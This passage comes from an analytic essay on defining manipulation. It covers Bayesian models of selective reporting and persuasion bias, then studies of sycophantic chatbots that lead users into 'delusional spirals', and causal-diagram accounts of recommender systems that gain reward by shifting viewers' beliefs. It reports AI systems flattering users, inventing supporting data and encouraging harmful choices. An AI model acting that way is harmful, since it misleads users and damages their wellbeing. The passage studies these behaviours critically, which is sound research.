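| Change in log-odds | +0.405 | +0.811 |
| Average change per round if the claim is true | −0.114 | +0.118 |

The last row is the average of the two changes, weighted by how often each report arrives. For the naive target, this is 0.64 × (−0.405) + 0.36 × 0.405 = −0.114. For the informed target, it is 0.64 × (−0.272) + 0.36 × 0.811 = +0.118.

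A credence of 99 percent corresponds to log-odds of about 4.6. If both targets start at even odds, after about 40 rounds the naive one will typically be 99 percent sure that cigarettes don't cause cancer, while after about 39 the informed one will typically be 99 percent sure that they do. Both have heard the same reports and applied Bayes' rule to each. With enough rounds the industry can mislead practically every naive target this badly, but no sender could do so to more than 1 in 99 informed targets.

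Knowing the selection rule protects the informed target from being misled, but she still learns more slowly than she would from all the data. If she saw both data points every round, she would need only about 28 rounds to be 99 percent sure of the truth. The delay grows with the number of data points the industry can choose from. If the industry saw ten a round and still reported one, the naive target would be 99 percent sure of the falsehood after about 12 rounds. The informed target would need about 250 rounds to be that sure of the truth, because the industry would almost always find something unfavourable whether or not the claim was true.

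### A condition about the target's model of the source

The example suggests a condition for manipulation: the change in the target's belief depends on her wrong model of how the influencer chooses his messages. To apply it, keep the messages fixed and compare two final states of belief:

change due to the wrong model = log-odds under the selection rule she assumes − log-odds under the rule he uses

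After 40 rounds, the naive target's log-odds average about −4.5. If she had known the rule, they would average about +4.7, so her wrong model shifts them by more than 9 in the industry's favour.

The condition fits the financial adviser who passes on only good news about a fund. If some good news turns up every week whether or not the fund is the better choice, a client who knew his rule would learn nothing from his calls and would stay at her original credence of 0.2. Her rise to 0.94 therefore depends entirely on her mistake about how he picks the news. It makes no difference whether she guesses that he wants her to buy, unlike in KBE, the logic for the trust-building seller.

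The condition is also more exact than a general requirement of concealment, because it separates the facts an influencer must reveal from those he can withhold. If a pamphlet has the tobacco committee's name on the cover, readers can see its source and, if they are alert, its purpose. They still can't tell from the cover how many unfavourable studies the committee went through to find the ones inside.

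The condition fits research on convenient topics less well. Hueper's studies could be a complete and fair sample of the research on asbestos. A reader who concludes from them that cigarettes are probably harmless has misjudged how asbestos bears on cigarettes, but she may have made no mistake about how anyone chose the studies. The condition could cover her only if it applied to all her beliefs about how the messages relate to the conclusion, and it would then be hard to distinguish from the idea that causing any error is manipulation.

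### Hearing the same study twice

In the main version of the tobacco model, a policymaker who hears about a study from both a scientist and the propagandist counts it twice. Weatherall and colleagues included this double counting because repetition does increase the impact of evidence. When they removed it, the results were similar but the propagandist was weaker, particularly against policymakers who listened to many scientists.

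In the earlier calculation, with 20 scientists doing ten trials each, a policymaker who counts repeats as new evidence has to listen to at least 16 of them to move towards the truth. One who recognises the repeats needs only 9, because the propagandist can't tell her anything new by repeating results from scientists she already listens to. If she listens to ten, she moves towards the truth if she recognises the repeats and away from it if she doesn't.

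DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel built a general model on this mistake in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2003). People with "persuasion bias" fail to account for possible repetition in what they hear. In the model, they repeatedly replace their own estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's latest estimates, using weights that never change. The first average is reasonable, but after that, part of what people hear is information that they have already used or that came from them. As a result, people's influence depends on their connections as well as their accuracy.

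The simplest case of repetition involves two people. Suppose the adviser calls the client every week to say that the fund will return 8 percent next year. The client starts at 2 percent and each week moves her estimate a quarter of the way to his. After one week she expects 3.5 percent, and after ten weeks about 7.7. He had one piece of information and gave it to her in the first week. If she recognised the other nine calls as repeats, she would still be at 3.5.

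*Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg, 2019) studies a biased newspaper whose report reaches voters directly and then again through social media. The repeats would have no effect if voters recognised their common source, but voters treat them as independent messages. This is also a wrong model of the source. The condition should therefore cover a target's beliefs about which messages share a source, as well as her beliefs about how the messages were selected.

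Repetition can matter even when people don't average estimates. In *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning*, Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2015) assume that people treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a full summary of the information those neighbours have. If this is their only departure from Bayesian reasoning, people combine the logarithms of those beliefs, so the influence of a repeated message builds up on the log-odds scale.

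The empirical evidence on persuasion bias is less clear. DeMarzo and colleagues predicted that people's opinions on many separate issues would converge to a single left-right line. Page (2020), in *An indirect test of the persuasion bias*, tested this with a large survey of political opinions taken shortly before a French presidential election, and found that the opinions were far from one-dimensional. This counts against the model as an account of how political opinion forms. It is weaker evidence that people recognise repeated information, because the prediction also requires them to keep averaging their opinions with others' in the same network for long enough.

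### Raising the weight

So far the weights have been fixed, but an influencer can also change them. *Trust and Manipulation in Social Networks*, by Manuel Förster, Ana Mauleon and Vincent Vannetelbosch (*Network Science*, 2016), adds this possibility to the averaging model. An agent can spend effort to make somebody else trust him more, so that she gives his opinion more weight and everyone else's proportionally less.

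In another version of the example, the adviser also listens to his client. His initial estimate is 8 percent and hers is 2 percent. Their information is equally good, so the best joint estimate is 5 percent. In the first case, each moves a quarter of the way towards the other every week. In the second case, he has won her over with compliments and expensive lunches, and she moves half of the way towards him every week.

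| Week | Adviser and client, equal weights | Adviser and client, her weight on him raised |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.00 and 2.00 | 8.00 and 2.00 |
| 1 | 6.50 and 3.50 | 6.50 and 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.75 and 4.25 | 6.13 and 5.75 |
| 3 | 5.38 and 4.63 | 6.03 and 5.94 |
| Long run | 5.00 | 6.00 |

In the long run, his original estimate counts for t ÷ (s + t) of their shared estimate, where t is the weight she gives him and s is the weight he gives her. With equal weights, this is a half. With the raised weight, it is 1/2 ÷ (1/4 + 1/2), or two thirds. He never has to misstate his opinion, and he gives her no further evidence about the fund.

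Whether the lunches made her estimate worse depends on how good his information is. If it were twice as good as hers, the best joint estimate would be 6, and the raised weight would have corrected a mistake. Förster, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch similarly find that, in larger networks, manipulating trust can spread misinformation but can also make people's final opinions more accurate if it shifts influence towards those whose information had received too little weight.

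The wrong-model condition can cover trust if the target's model of the source includes how reliable he is. The larger weight the client gives the adviser's information is then a mistake if that information is no better than hers. If it is twice as good, the condition is not met, even though the lunches tell her nothing about his accuracy, because the condition depends only on where her beliefs end up. That seems too lenient towards the adviser, who would have bought the same lunches either way.

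Later models combine averaging with deliberate misreporting. *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (2025) reports that strategic agents can affect the consensus by several orders of magnitude even if they make up only 1 percent of a network. They have less power over people who give more weight to their own opinions. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) extends the averaging rule to people who are connected through several networks at once and are penalised for lying.

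### What the teacher leaves out

The physics teacher also selects her evidence. She could drop many things, but she chooses six demonstrations that she knows will give clear results. Her pupil may not have thought about how she chose them, and if he assumes she picked them at random, he has the wrong model of her selection.

But his change of mind doesn't depend on that mistake. If heavy things fell faster even without air, the teacher couldn't find an ordinary coin and feather that landed together in an evacuated tube, however long she searched. So the demonstration is strong evidence even for a pupil who knows that she looked for the most convincing one. By contrast, the tobacco committee could find a study that counted against a link with cancer in most years, whether or not cigarettes caused it. A selection rule matters less when the results are reliable, which is also why large studies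 left the propagandist with so few misleading results to publicise.

Suppose a lecturer in medicine, a noisier subject, is teaching students that a drug works. The claim is true, and the evidence has the same probabilities as in the tobacco example. She reports a favourable data point whenever there is one. A naive student's log-odds rise by about 0.276 a round, and he becomes 99 percent sure after about 17 rounds. The log-odds of a student who knew her selection rule would rise by about 0.099 a round, and he would need about 47 rounds. Nearly two thirds of the naive student's progress towards the truth therefore depends on his wrong model of how she selects the data.

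Calling the lecturer a manipulator would be harsh if she is only trying to fit a large subject into a short course. Weatherall and colleagues mention university teachers and people who write literature reviews as possible unwitting propagandists, since they can hardly avoid using their own beliefs to choose what to present. But applying the condition to her does reveal a real fault, because her students end up more confident than the evidence warrants. She can mostly correct it by telling them that she picked trials that worked and that others didn't, whereas the adviser would lose his sale if he made the same kind of admission.

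The condition also covers sources that aren't trying to influence anyone. Suppose an aviation authority publishes a report on every accident, with a title that identifies it as an accident report. A nervous passenger reads one a day, forgets about the millions of flights that landed safely, and comes to believe that he will probably die on his next trip. His belief depends entirely on a wrong model of how the reports reach him, but the authority has not manipulated him.

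As with the pupil who overreacts to honest evidence, the definition has to require that the influencer relies on the target's mistake. One test is whether the influencer would choose different messages if he expected the target to understand his selection rule. The authority would publish the same reports for readers who understood them perfectly, and the physics teacher would still bring her tube, so neither counts as a manipulator. Nor does the journalist who follows the Fairness Doctrine, even though he slows the public's learning. The adviser, however, would have no reason to keep calling a client who had learned to ignore him.

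The word "wrong" causes a further difficulty. *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (2009) notes that a Bayesian who is unsure what type of person is giving her information can be misled if that person is the type that intends to mislead. Suppose a target thinks there is a 90 percent chance that her source reports data points at random and a 10 percent chance that it follows the tobacco industry's rule. This may be an accurate view of sources in general. If her source in fact follows the industry's rule and the claim is true, 64 percent of the reports will go against the claim. A source reporting at random would produce almost the same share, 60 percent, if the claim were false.

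After 40 rounds, her credence in the true claim has typically fallen from 0.5 to about 0.12. It takes about 650 rounds on average before she thinks it as likely that the claim is true and the source slanted as that the claim is false and the source fair. Her beliefs about the source are reasonable throughout. The comparison between the two selection rules still gives the right result, because she would have moved towards the truth if she had known which rule her source was using. So the condition should require only that the target's model leaves out something about the selection that would have changed her conclusion, even if nothing in the model is false.

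## A chatbot that agrees with its user: false belief without a plan

The tobacco industry wanted policymakers to doubt one particular claim. A chatbot that supports whatever its users already think can mislead them just as badly without favouring any claim. Researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy. It comes largely from training, in which developers adjust chatbots towards the replies that users rate highly, and users often rate agreement highly.

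In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) cite a count of almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people confident in outlandish beliefs. To find out whether sycophancy could cause this "delusional spiralling" in someone who reasons perfectly, they simulated a user who always follows Bayes' rule.

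### One round of conversation

The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and she starts with a credence of 0.5 in each answer. In the simulations, the true answer is that they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, which she draws at random according to her credences. If she is 60 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 60 percent of such rounds.
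2. The bot privately draws two data points, such as headlines from that day's news. Each supports the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one data point. With probability π, it picks the reply that will most increase the user's credence in the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it is impartial and truthfully reports one of the two at random.
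4. The user updates her credences by Bayes' rule.

The number π is the bot's degree of sycophancy. Suppose the user says she has doubts about the flu jab. The day's headlines are that a study found no link between vaccines and autism and that a child had a severe allergic reaction. A sycophantic bot that reports only true data will mention the allergic reaction. A sycophantic bot that can make things up might instead claim that the study found a link.

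A user who takes the reply at face value gives it a likelihood ratio of 3/2, so her credence that vaccines are dangerous rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This makes her more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round, and a sycophantic bot will support it again. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral catastrophic if she reaches 99 percent confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. She reaches that level after hearing 12 more replies for the false answer than for the true one.

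### Two users and two bots

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1. The naive user assumes the bot is always impartial, while the informed user allows for sycophancy but doesn't know π. The table compares how often each user spirals catastrophically with how often the same user would with an impartial bot.

| | Bot that may invent data | Bot that reports only true data |
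|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Higher from π = 0.1 upwards, reaching 50 percent at π = 1 | Higher from π = 0.1 upwards, but the rate rises much more slowly |
| Informed user | Higher for π between 0.1 and 0.5; the rate declines from about 0.6 | Higher from π = 0.2 upwards |

The paper shows these rates mostly as curves, but we can calculate some of them for the naive user from the paper's settings. An impartial bot would mislead her this badly in about 0.7 percent of conversations, through bad luck with the data. At π = 0.5, the rate would be at most 31 percent for a bot that may invent data and at most 6 percent for one that reports only true data. At π = 1, the truthful bot's rate would be at most 15 percent.

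At π = 1, the inventing bot only repeats the user's opinion back to her, so she is equally likely to end up convinced of either answer. Chandra and colleagues write that the outcome depends on the opinion she voices first, but she ends up convinced of that opinion only about three times in four, because she can still change her mind in the early rounds.

A truthful sycophant uses the same reporting rule as the tobacco industry when the user states the false answer. If she states the true answer, 84 percent of its sycophantic replies support the truth, compared with 60 percent of an impartial bot's replies, so sycophancy helps some users reach the truth sooner.

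A bot that invents replies could mislead the user even if it weren't trying to agree with her. To separate the effect of invention from that of agreement, Chandra and colleagues included a control bot that, with probability π, invents a reply at random. This bot also causes spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic inventor does at every value of π above 0. At π = 1, the naive user would spiral in about 23 percent of conversations with the control bot. Its inventions push her in both directions whatever she believes, whereas sycophantic ones push her further in the direction she already leans.

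### Why conversations run to extremes

For a naive user and an inventing bot with π = 0.8, the replies favour the truth on average when her credence in it is above 0.475. Below that, they favour the falsehood, and more strongly the lower her credence falls. This explains why some simulated users quickly learn the truth while others become sure of the falsehood.

If π is below 1/6, there is no such tipping point, and even a user who is convinced of the falsehood moves back towards the truth on average. For the bot that reports only true data, the tipping point disappears when π is below about 0.42.

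Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, object that earlier models, including the one by Chandra and colleagues, explain such transitions only by heuristic arguments and case studies. They model the user's log-odds L as changing continuously. In the version where she has no prior bias, the equation is:

rate of change of L = a × L − 2r × sinh L

The first term is feedback from the chatbot, and a is how strongly it echoes the user multiplied by how much she loves flattery. The second term is her tendency to return to an undecided state, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows roughly exponentially. If a is less than 2r, she ends up undecided. Above that threshold, even a slight leaning in either direction grows until the two terms balance. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, she settles at about 90 percent confidence in one of the answers.

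Ghosh and colleagues also find that strong, authentic outside evidence can correct the user's false belief. They represent an informed user by setting her love of flattery close to zero, which removes the feedback. They therefore assume that awareness protects people, while Chandra and colleagues test how much it does.

A bot can cause a spiral without picking the most flattering reply. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) study a milder bot, which generates data as though the user's stated opinion were true. They prove that the user's credence stays the same on average. If a hundred users each start with a credence of 0.3 in a falsehood, about 30 will eventually become convinced of it and the other 70 of the truth, though none of them has learned anything about the world.

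The users' credences are martingales, like those of the judge who knew how the prosecutor had designed his test, but here the data have no connection with the truth. The users couldn't discover this from the replies alone, because the replies look just like what they would expect from an honest source. They would have to notice that the replies keep matching what they have just said.

### A user who suspects flattery

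The informed user in the simulations starts by considering every value of π equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about vaccines and about π together. If the bot keeps agreeing with her, she concludes that π is high and gives its replies less weight.

This protects her well but not completely. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the scale on the graphs stops at 1.5 percent for informed users, compared with 60 percent for naive users. So fewer than about 1.5 percent of informed users spiral catastrophically at any value of π.

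The truthful bot misleads informed users more often than the inventing bot, probably because it is harder to detect. If the user states the false answer, an impartial bot supports her 40 percent of the time, a truthful sycophant 64 percent of the time, and an inventing sycophant every time. Informed users therefore quickly detect an extremely sycophantic inventing bot, which is why it misleads them less often at high values of π.

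Chandra and colleagues write that the informed user remains vulnerable "despite having full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy", and they compare her to the judge. But the judge knew which test the prosecutor had run, while this user doesn't know how often the bot is sycophantic. If she knew, the bound from the prosecutor's case would limit her risk of a catastrophic spiral to 1 in 99 at every value of π.

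Because she is unsure of π, this bound applies only to her average risk over the values she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her risk at one value can be above 1 in 99 if it is low enough at others. With 11 equally likely values, it could in principle reach 11 percent at one of them, though it stays far below that in the simulations. If every chatbot on the market had the value of π that misleads her most, the bound on the average would not keep her risk to 1 in 99.

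Even an ideal reasoner who is 99 percent sure of something will occasionally be wrong, so some catastrophic spirals are unavoidable. Sycophancy raises their rate among informed users by less than 1.5 percentage points. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the increase can be small, but quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

Some real users are less cautious than the informed user in the model. Chat transcripts show that Torres came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral. In several studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

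### From simulated users to real ones

The model reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question and can't be used to estimate how often real people spiral, as The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out. Its predictions also depend heavily on π. Chandra and colleagues estimate π at 50 to 70 percent for leading models, based on measurements by Fanous and others in 2025. Batista and Griffiths describe the same research as finding sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 percent of cases, but a change from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7 percent. If π is 15 percent, a naive user talking to an inventing bot would spiral in at most 6 percent of conversations, instead of up to 31 percent.

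The simulated user also has no other source of information. If she is already convinced of the falsehood and talks to a truthful bot with π = 0.7, its replies lower her log-odds for the truth by about 0.06 a round on average. One impartial data point a round from a doctor or a newspaper would raise them by about 0.08. Chandra and colleagues mention withdrawal from social circles as a symptom that their model leaves out, but it could also be a cause. Torres cut ties with the people most likely to contradict his chatbot.

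A single number for sycophancy may also be too simple. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) argues that sycophantic praise is a different behaviour from sycophantic agreement, in which a model echoes a claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give. Only agreement has a direct counterpart in π. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) finds that in conversations involving delusions and distress, long runs of emotional validation tend to be followed by lower safety scores. Long runs of hedging, which researchers also count as sycophantic, tend to be followed by slightly higher scores.

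Batista and Griffiths tested their model on 557 people, who had to discover a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After each of the first two rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another set.

| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
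|---|---|---|
| Showed random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed sets that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Showed sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Behaved as it does by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had no instructions about which sets to choose, but its effects were similar to those of the chatbot that confirmed people's guesses. Another chatbot was told to make participants feel intelligent, also without instructions about the sets. It did no worse than the default, and 11.8 percent of its users found the rule. This suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise.

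However, the task makes sycophancy look especially harmful. People tend to guess a rule narrower than the true one, such as "even numbers that go up by two", and every set that fits their guess also fits the true rule. A chatbot that confirms the guess can therefore never expose the mistake. Batista and Griffiths also acknowledge that the task is abstract and low-stakes, so people might respond differently when the subject is politics or their own lives.

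A study of personal advice, described in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, found that chatbots were on average 49 percent more likely than people to affirm a user's existing point of view. Sycophantic advice about relationships made people more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise. Shaoshuai Meng questions the comparison with people in a letter to *Science*, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). Meng argues that highly rated online comments may not capture how people behave in real social interactions, where they also flatter one another.

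### Influence without a target belief

Chandra and colleagues stress that their bot only validates what the user says in each round and has no goal of convincing her of either answer. If she becomes certain of a falsehood, that results from the interaction, not from a plan. A definition of manipulation that requires the influencer to aim at a particular final belief would therefore never apply to the bot. It could still apply to the physics teacher, because she does have a belief in mind for her pupil.

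Whether the bot meets a definition depends on how far ahead the definition requires the influencer to look. Brännström and colleagues, who modelled the crossbow dialogue, require only that the influencer expects the target to believe something at the next step. The sycophantic bot comes close to meeting this condition in each round, because it chooses the reply that will most increase the user's credence in what she has just said. It therefore always has a target belief, although the user chooses which belief that is.

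A condition based only on effects would count the bot as manipulative, but it would also count the impartial bot as manipulative in the 0.7 percent of conversations that go wrong through bad luck. A condition that requires the user to have a wrong model of the source works better. A naive user assumes that π is 0. If she knew that the bot invented every reply to agree with her, she would learn nothing about vaccines from it and her belief would stay at 0.5, so the whole change in her belief depends on her mistake.

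But the naive user makes the same kind of mistake about the control bot, which invents replies at random and seems more like a broken thermometer than a manipulator. To exclude the control bot, the condition would have to require that the influencer's choice of message depends on what the target believes. This requirement can only supplement the wrong-model condition, because a good teacher also meets it when she picks demonstrations that address her pupil's particular error.

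### Manipulation or flattery?

Klenk's indifference account gives the best grounds for calling the bot manipulative. It doesn't require anybody to intend the result, as long as the influence has a function. Klenk applies the account to YouTube's "watch next" algorithm. The sycophantic bot fits just as well, because its function is to validate the user and it chooses replies without regard to whether they are good reasons. DarkBench, a test of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, also includes sycophancy among its six categories, as VentureBeat reports.

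Klenk concedes that his account must avoid classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly. On his account, the sycophantic bot also manipulates a user who is right about vaccines, even when it shows her only true data and she reaches the truth sooner than she otherwise would. That may be acceptable, since people can manipulate others into true beliefs, but we can then no longer infer from the label whether anything has gone wrong with what she believes.

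*Alignment Without Understanding*, a 2025 paper on communication research, defines sycophancy as output oriented towards pleasing or affirming the user, whether or not the content is accurate. It describes flattery as related to deception but distinct from it. A researcher quoted by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) attributes delusional spirals less to an "evil AI" than to poorly calibrated social behaviour, in which systems defer to users to be better assistants.

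Sycophancy may resemble being too easily persuaded. *BASIL* (2025) treats a user's stated belief as evidence given to the model and measures how far the model's answer then departs from Bayes' rule. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly interprets sycophancy about facts as giving the user's word more weight than it deserves. On this interpretation, the user's opinion shifts the model's answer, and she then takes that answer as independent support for her opinion, like the people in formal models who fail to recognise repeated information. The same paper finds that sycophancy and useful updating share some internal components, so a developer who suppresses sycophancy may also make the model worse at accepting correct information from users.

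Chandra and colleagues compare their bot to yes-men. An employee who praises all his boss's ideas to get a promotion is manipulating the boss's opinion of him. If the boss then launches a terrible product, the boss's false belief about the market is a side effect that the employee may not care about or may even regret. Similarly, a chatbot trained on user ratings influences its users in ways that win approval, and their false belief that vaccines are dangerous is a side effect. It seems more accurate to say that the chatbot flatters them into this error than that it manipulates them into it.

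The tobacco case suggested testing whether an influencer relies on the target's mistake by asking whether he would send different messages to someone who understood his selection rule. The simulated bot would send the same messages, because it chooses its replies as if every user were naive. For a real chatbot, the test has to cover training as well as individual conversations. If people who recognised empty agreement stopped rating it highly, training would produce a less sycophantic chatbot, and the present one's behaviour would therefore depend partly on their failure to recognise it. But some people understand what the chatbot is doing and still approve. Chandra and colleagues quote one who said it was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

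## A recommender that changes its users: incentive, intent and harm in causal models

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user. Like a chatbot trained on user ratings, it usually learns from people's reactions, such as what they click on or watch. If people who hold a certain belief watch more, training may favour recommendations that spread that belief, even if nobody told the system to promote it. Researchers use causal diagrams to work out when a training objective creates this kind of incentive, and what else must be true for the result to count as manipulation.

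### Ten clips about crime

Suppose a video app has two kinds of clip, gardening and local crime, and scores a point whenever a viewer finishes one. One viewer finishes a gardening clip with probability 0.6 and a crime clip with probability equal to his credence that crime in his city is rising. That credence starts at 0.5, and each crime clip he sees raises it by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.9. All the clips are accurate, but crime in the city is falling.

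| Clips shown | Expected score, gardening only | Expected score, crime only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

An app that maximises its score on one clip will show the user gardening. Over ten clips, it scores higher by showing crime, because the early crime clips raise the credence that makes him finish the later ones.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents such situations with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has decision nodes for the system's choices, utility nodes for what the system maximises, and structure nodes for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. In the app's diagram, one arrow runs from the first clip to whether the viewer finishes it. Another runs from the first clip to his later credence, and a third runs from that credence to whether he finishes the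 second clip.

The second route gives the app a possible reason to change what he believes. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive and define it by a comparison. Take an optimal plan and work out its expected reward. Then work it out again with one variable set to the value it would have had under a different decision, while the rest of the plan stays the same. The system has an incentive to control that variable if the two results differ for every optimal plan. For a decision d, a variable X and a total reward U:

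E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

The best plan for ten clips is to show only crime, which scores 8.0. If the viewer's credence had stayed at 0.5, as it would under the gardening plan, the same clips would have scored 5.0, so the app gains three points by changing his belief.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path from the decision through the variable to the reward. With one clip there is no such path, because his credence after the clip doesn't affect anything the app scores. With two clips there is a path, but no incentive with these numbers, because gardening is still the best plan and its score doesn't depend on what he believes about crime. A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of a diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is.

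A recommender that optimises only one step ahead can still have some room to manipulate users. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that recommenders may have learned to promote angry posts and clickbait because these get the next click. Platforms began to consider optimising for long-term engagement partly to reduce clickbait, but a longer horizon allows slower influence that is harder to detect. A company can also lengthen the horizon unintentionally. If it repeatedly retrains and adjusts a system that optimises only for the next click, and keeps the versions that earn the most over a month, it selects for long-term effects on users.

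### What counts as intending a belief

Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle which of these a definition must include, and each has counterexamples.

An incentive to change users' beliefs is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on the incentive if it has too little data or gets stuck on a mediocre strategy, and acting on it isn't always manipulation. For example, a program that chooses maths exercises needs an incentive to change what its pupils believe in order to be useful. A language model without such an incentive can still pick up manipulative phrases by imitating the novels in its training data.

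Intent is supposed to separate systematic influence from accidents. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. They also summarise two more exact proposals:

- For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends an action, roughly, if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better by its own model of the world and its own utility function.
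- For Ashton, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

By the first test, an app that plans to show ten crime clips intends to show them, but the test doesn't establish whether it shows them for their effect on the viewer's belief. The second test is about results, so it can be applied to the belief itself. However, the app records only what the viewer watches. If this means it can't observe his credence, by the second test it doesn't intend the credence to rise, even though its whole plan depends on that rise.

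Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that handles this case better. An agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he foresees it.

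Suppose the viewer's credence were guaranteed to rise to 0.6 after the first clip, whatever the clip was about. The video app could then open with gardening and follow it with nine crime clips, scoring 8.1 instead of the original plan's 8.0. Without the guarantee, the new plan would score only 7.7. The app therefore opens with a crime clip in the original plan in order to change what the viewer believes, and by this test it intends the change.

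Unlike the model of the crossbow dialogue, this test also clears the doctor who refers an anxious patient for a biopsy, because she would still refer him if he were going to worry anyway.

Ward and colleagues use a recommender to criticise another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions, that of intending to bring about an outcome. Suppose a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, and this earns the system more than any recommendation could. They argue that the older definition implies that the system intends him to "watch" only when he is asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. Their own definition excludes this, since the system can't make him fall asleep.

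Intent provably requires the same kind of path as an instrumental control incentive. If no causal path leads from the decision through the viewer's belief to the reward, the system can't intend to change the belief. But an incentive depends on what an optimal system would gain, while intent depends on why this system chose its policy.

Nobody can read a system's reasons directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test of intent, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. When they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it stopped hinting once he had said the word but continued if he said "apple" instead. By this test, it intended "banana" but not "apple".

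Another of their examples shows how the behavioural test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but the test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him how to make the explosive. To use the test on a recommender, an investigator would have to fix a viewer's belief without changing anything else that affects the recommendations.

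Even a reliable test for intent wouldn't show that manipulation requires it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a definition without intent is too broad, because a system that tries random actions during training may do something manipulative by accident. But a definition that includes intent relies on a concept that has no agreed measure. Intent to change someone's beliefs also isn't sufficient for manipulation, since a physics teacher who intends to change her pupil's mind isn't necessarily manipulating him.

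### Covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They think manipulation probably requires covertness. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if they don't.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, make the common argument that manipulation need not be covert, since guilt trips can work even when the target recognises them. They would use covertness as an indicator of manipulation but not as a strict requirement. Covertness isn't sufficient either, since few people know how a harmless spelling corrector works.

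It is also hard to measure. Researchers could ask users whether a system is influencing them, but the users may not know, and the question may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could also test how well users understand the system, for example by asking them to predict what it will do. The viewer may know that software picks his clips and still treat them as a fair sample of local news. To discover his mistake, researchers would have to ask him how often the app would show crime clips if crime were falling.

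Carroll and colleagues cite Richens and others, who define an action as harmful to a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. By this definition, some manipulation is harmless. Registering people as organ donors unless they opt out, rather than asking them to opt in, greatly increases registrations because people tend to keep the default. If this is manipulation, it may still do more good than harm, although one could count the loss of deliberation as a harm in itself. Harm can also occur without manipulation, as when a misprint in a recipe harms a cook.

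### Three definitions, three apps

Franklin and colleagues adopt a definition that combines the first three axes. A system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, and does so intentionally and covertly.

*Alignment of Language Agents* defines manipulation without reference to intent, because intent is hard to attribute to AI systems. Instead, the definition requires that the person's response benefit the system, which can mean a higher reward or a lower loss in training. The person must also have responded this way because their deliberation was bypassed, their mental state was faulty, or they were under pressure. The benefit requirement separates manipulation from error, since a system gains nothing from a random mistake. The definition was written for systems that produce text, but it extends easily to recommendations.

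The third is the usual definition of deception, which Carroll and colleagues summarise as intending to make someone believe something the deceiver believes is false. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

The table applies these definitions to three versions of the recommender:

- The planner maximises its score over ten clips, as above.
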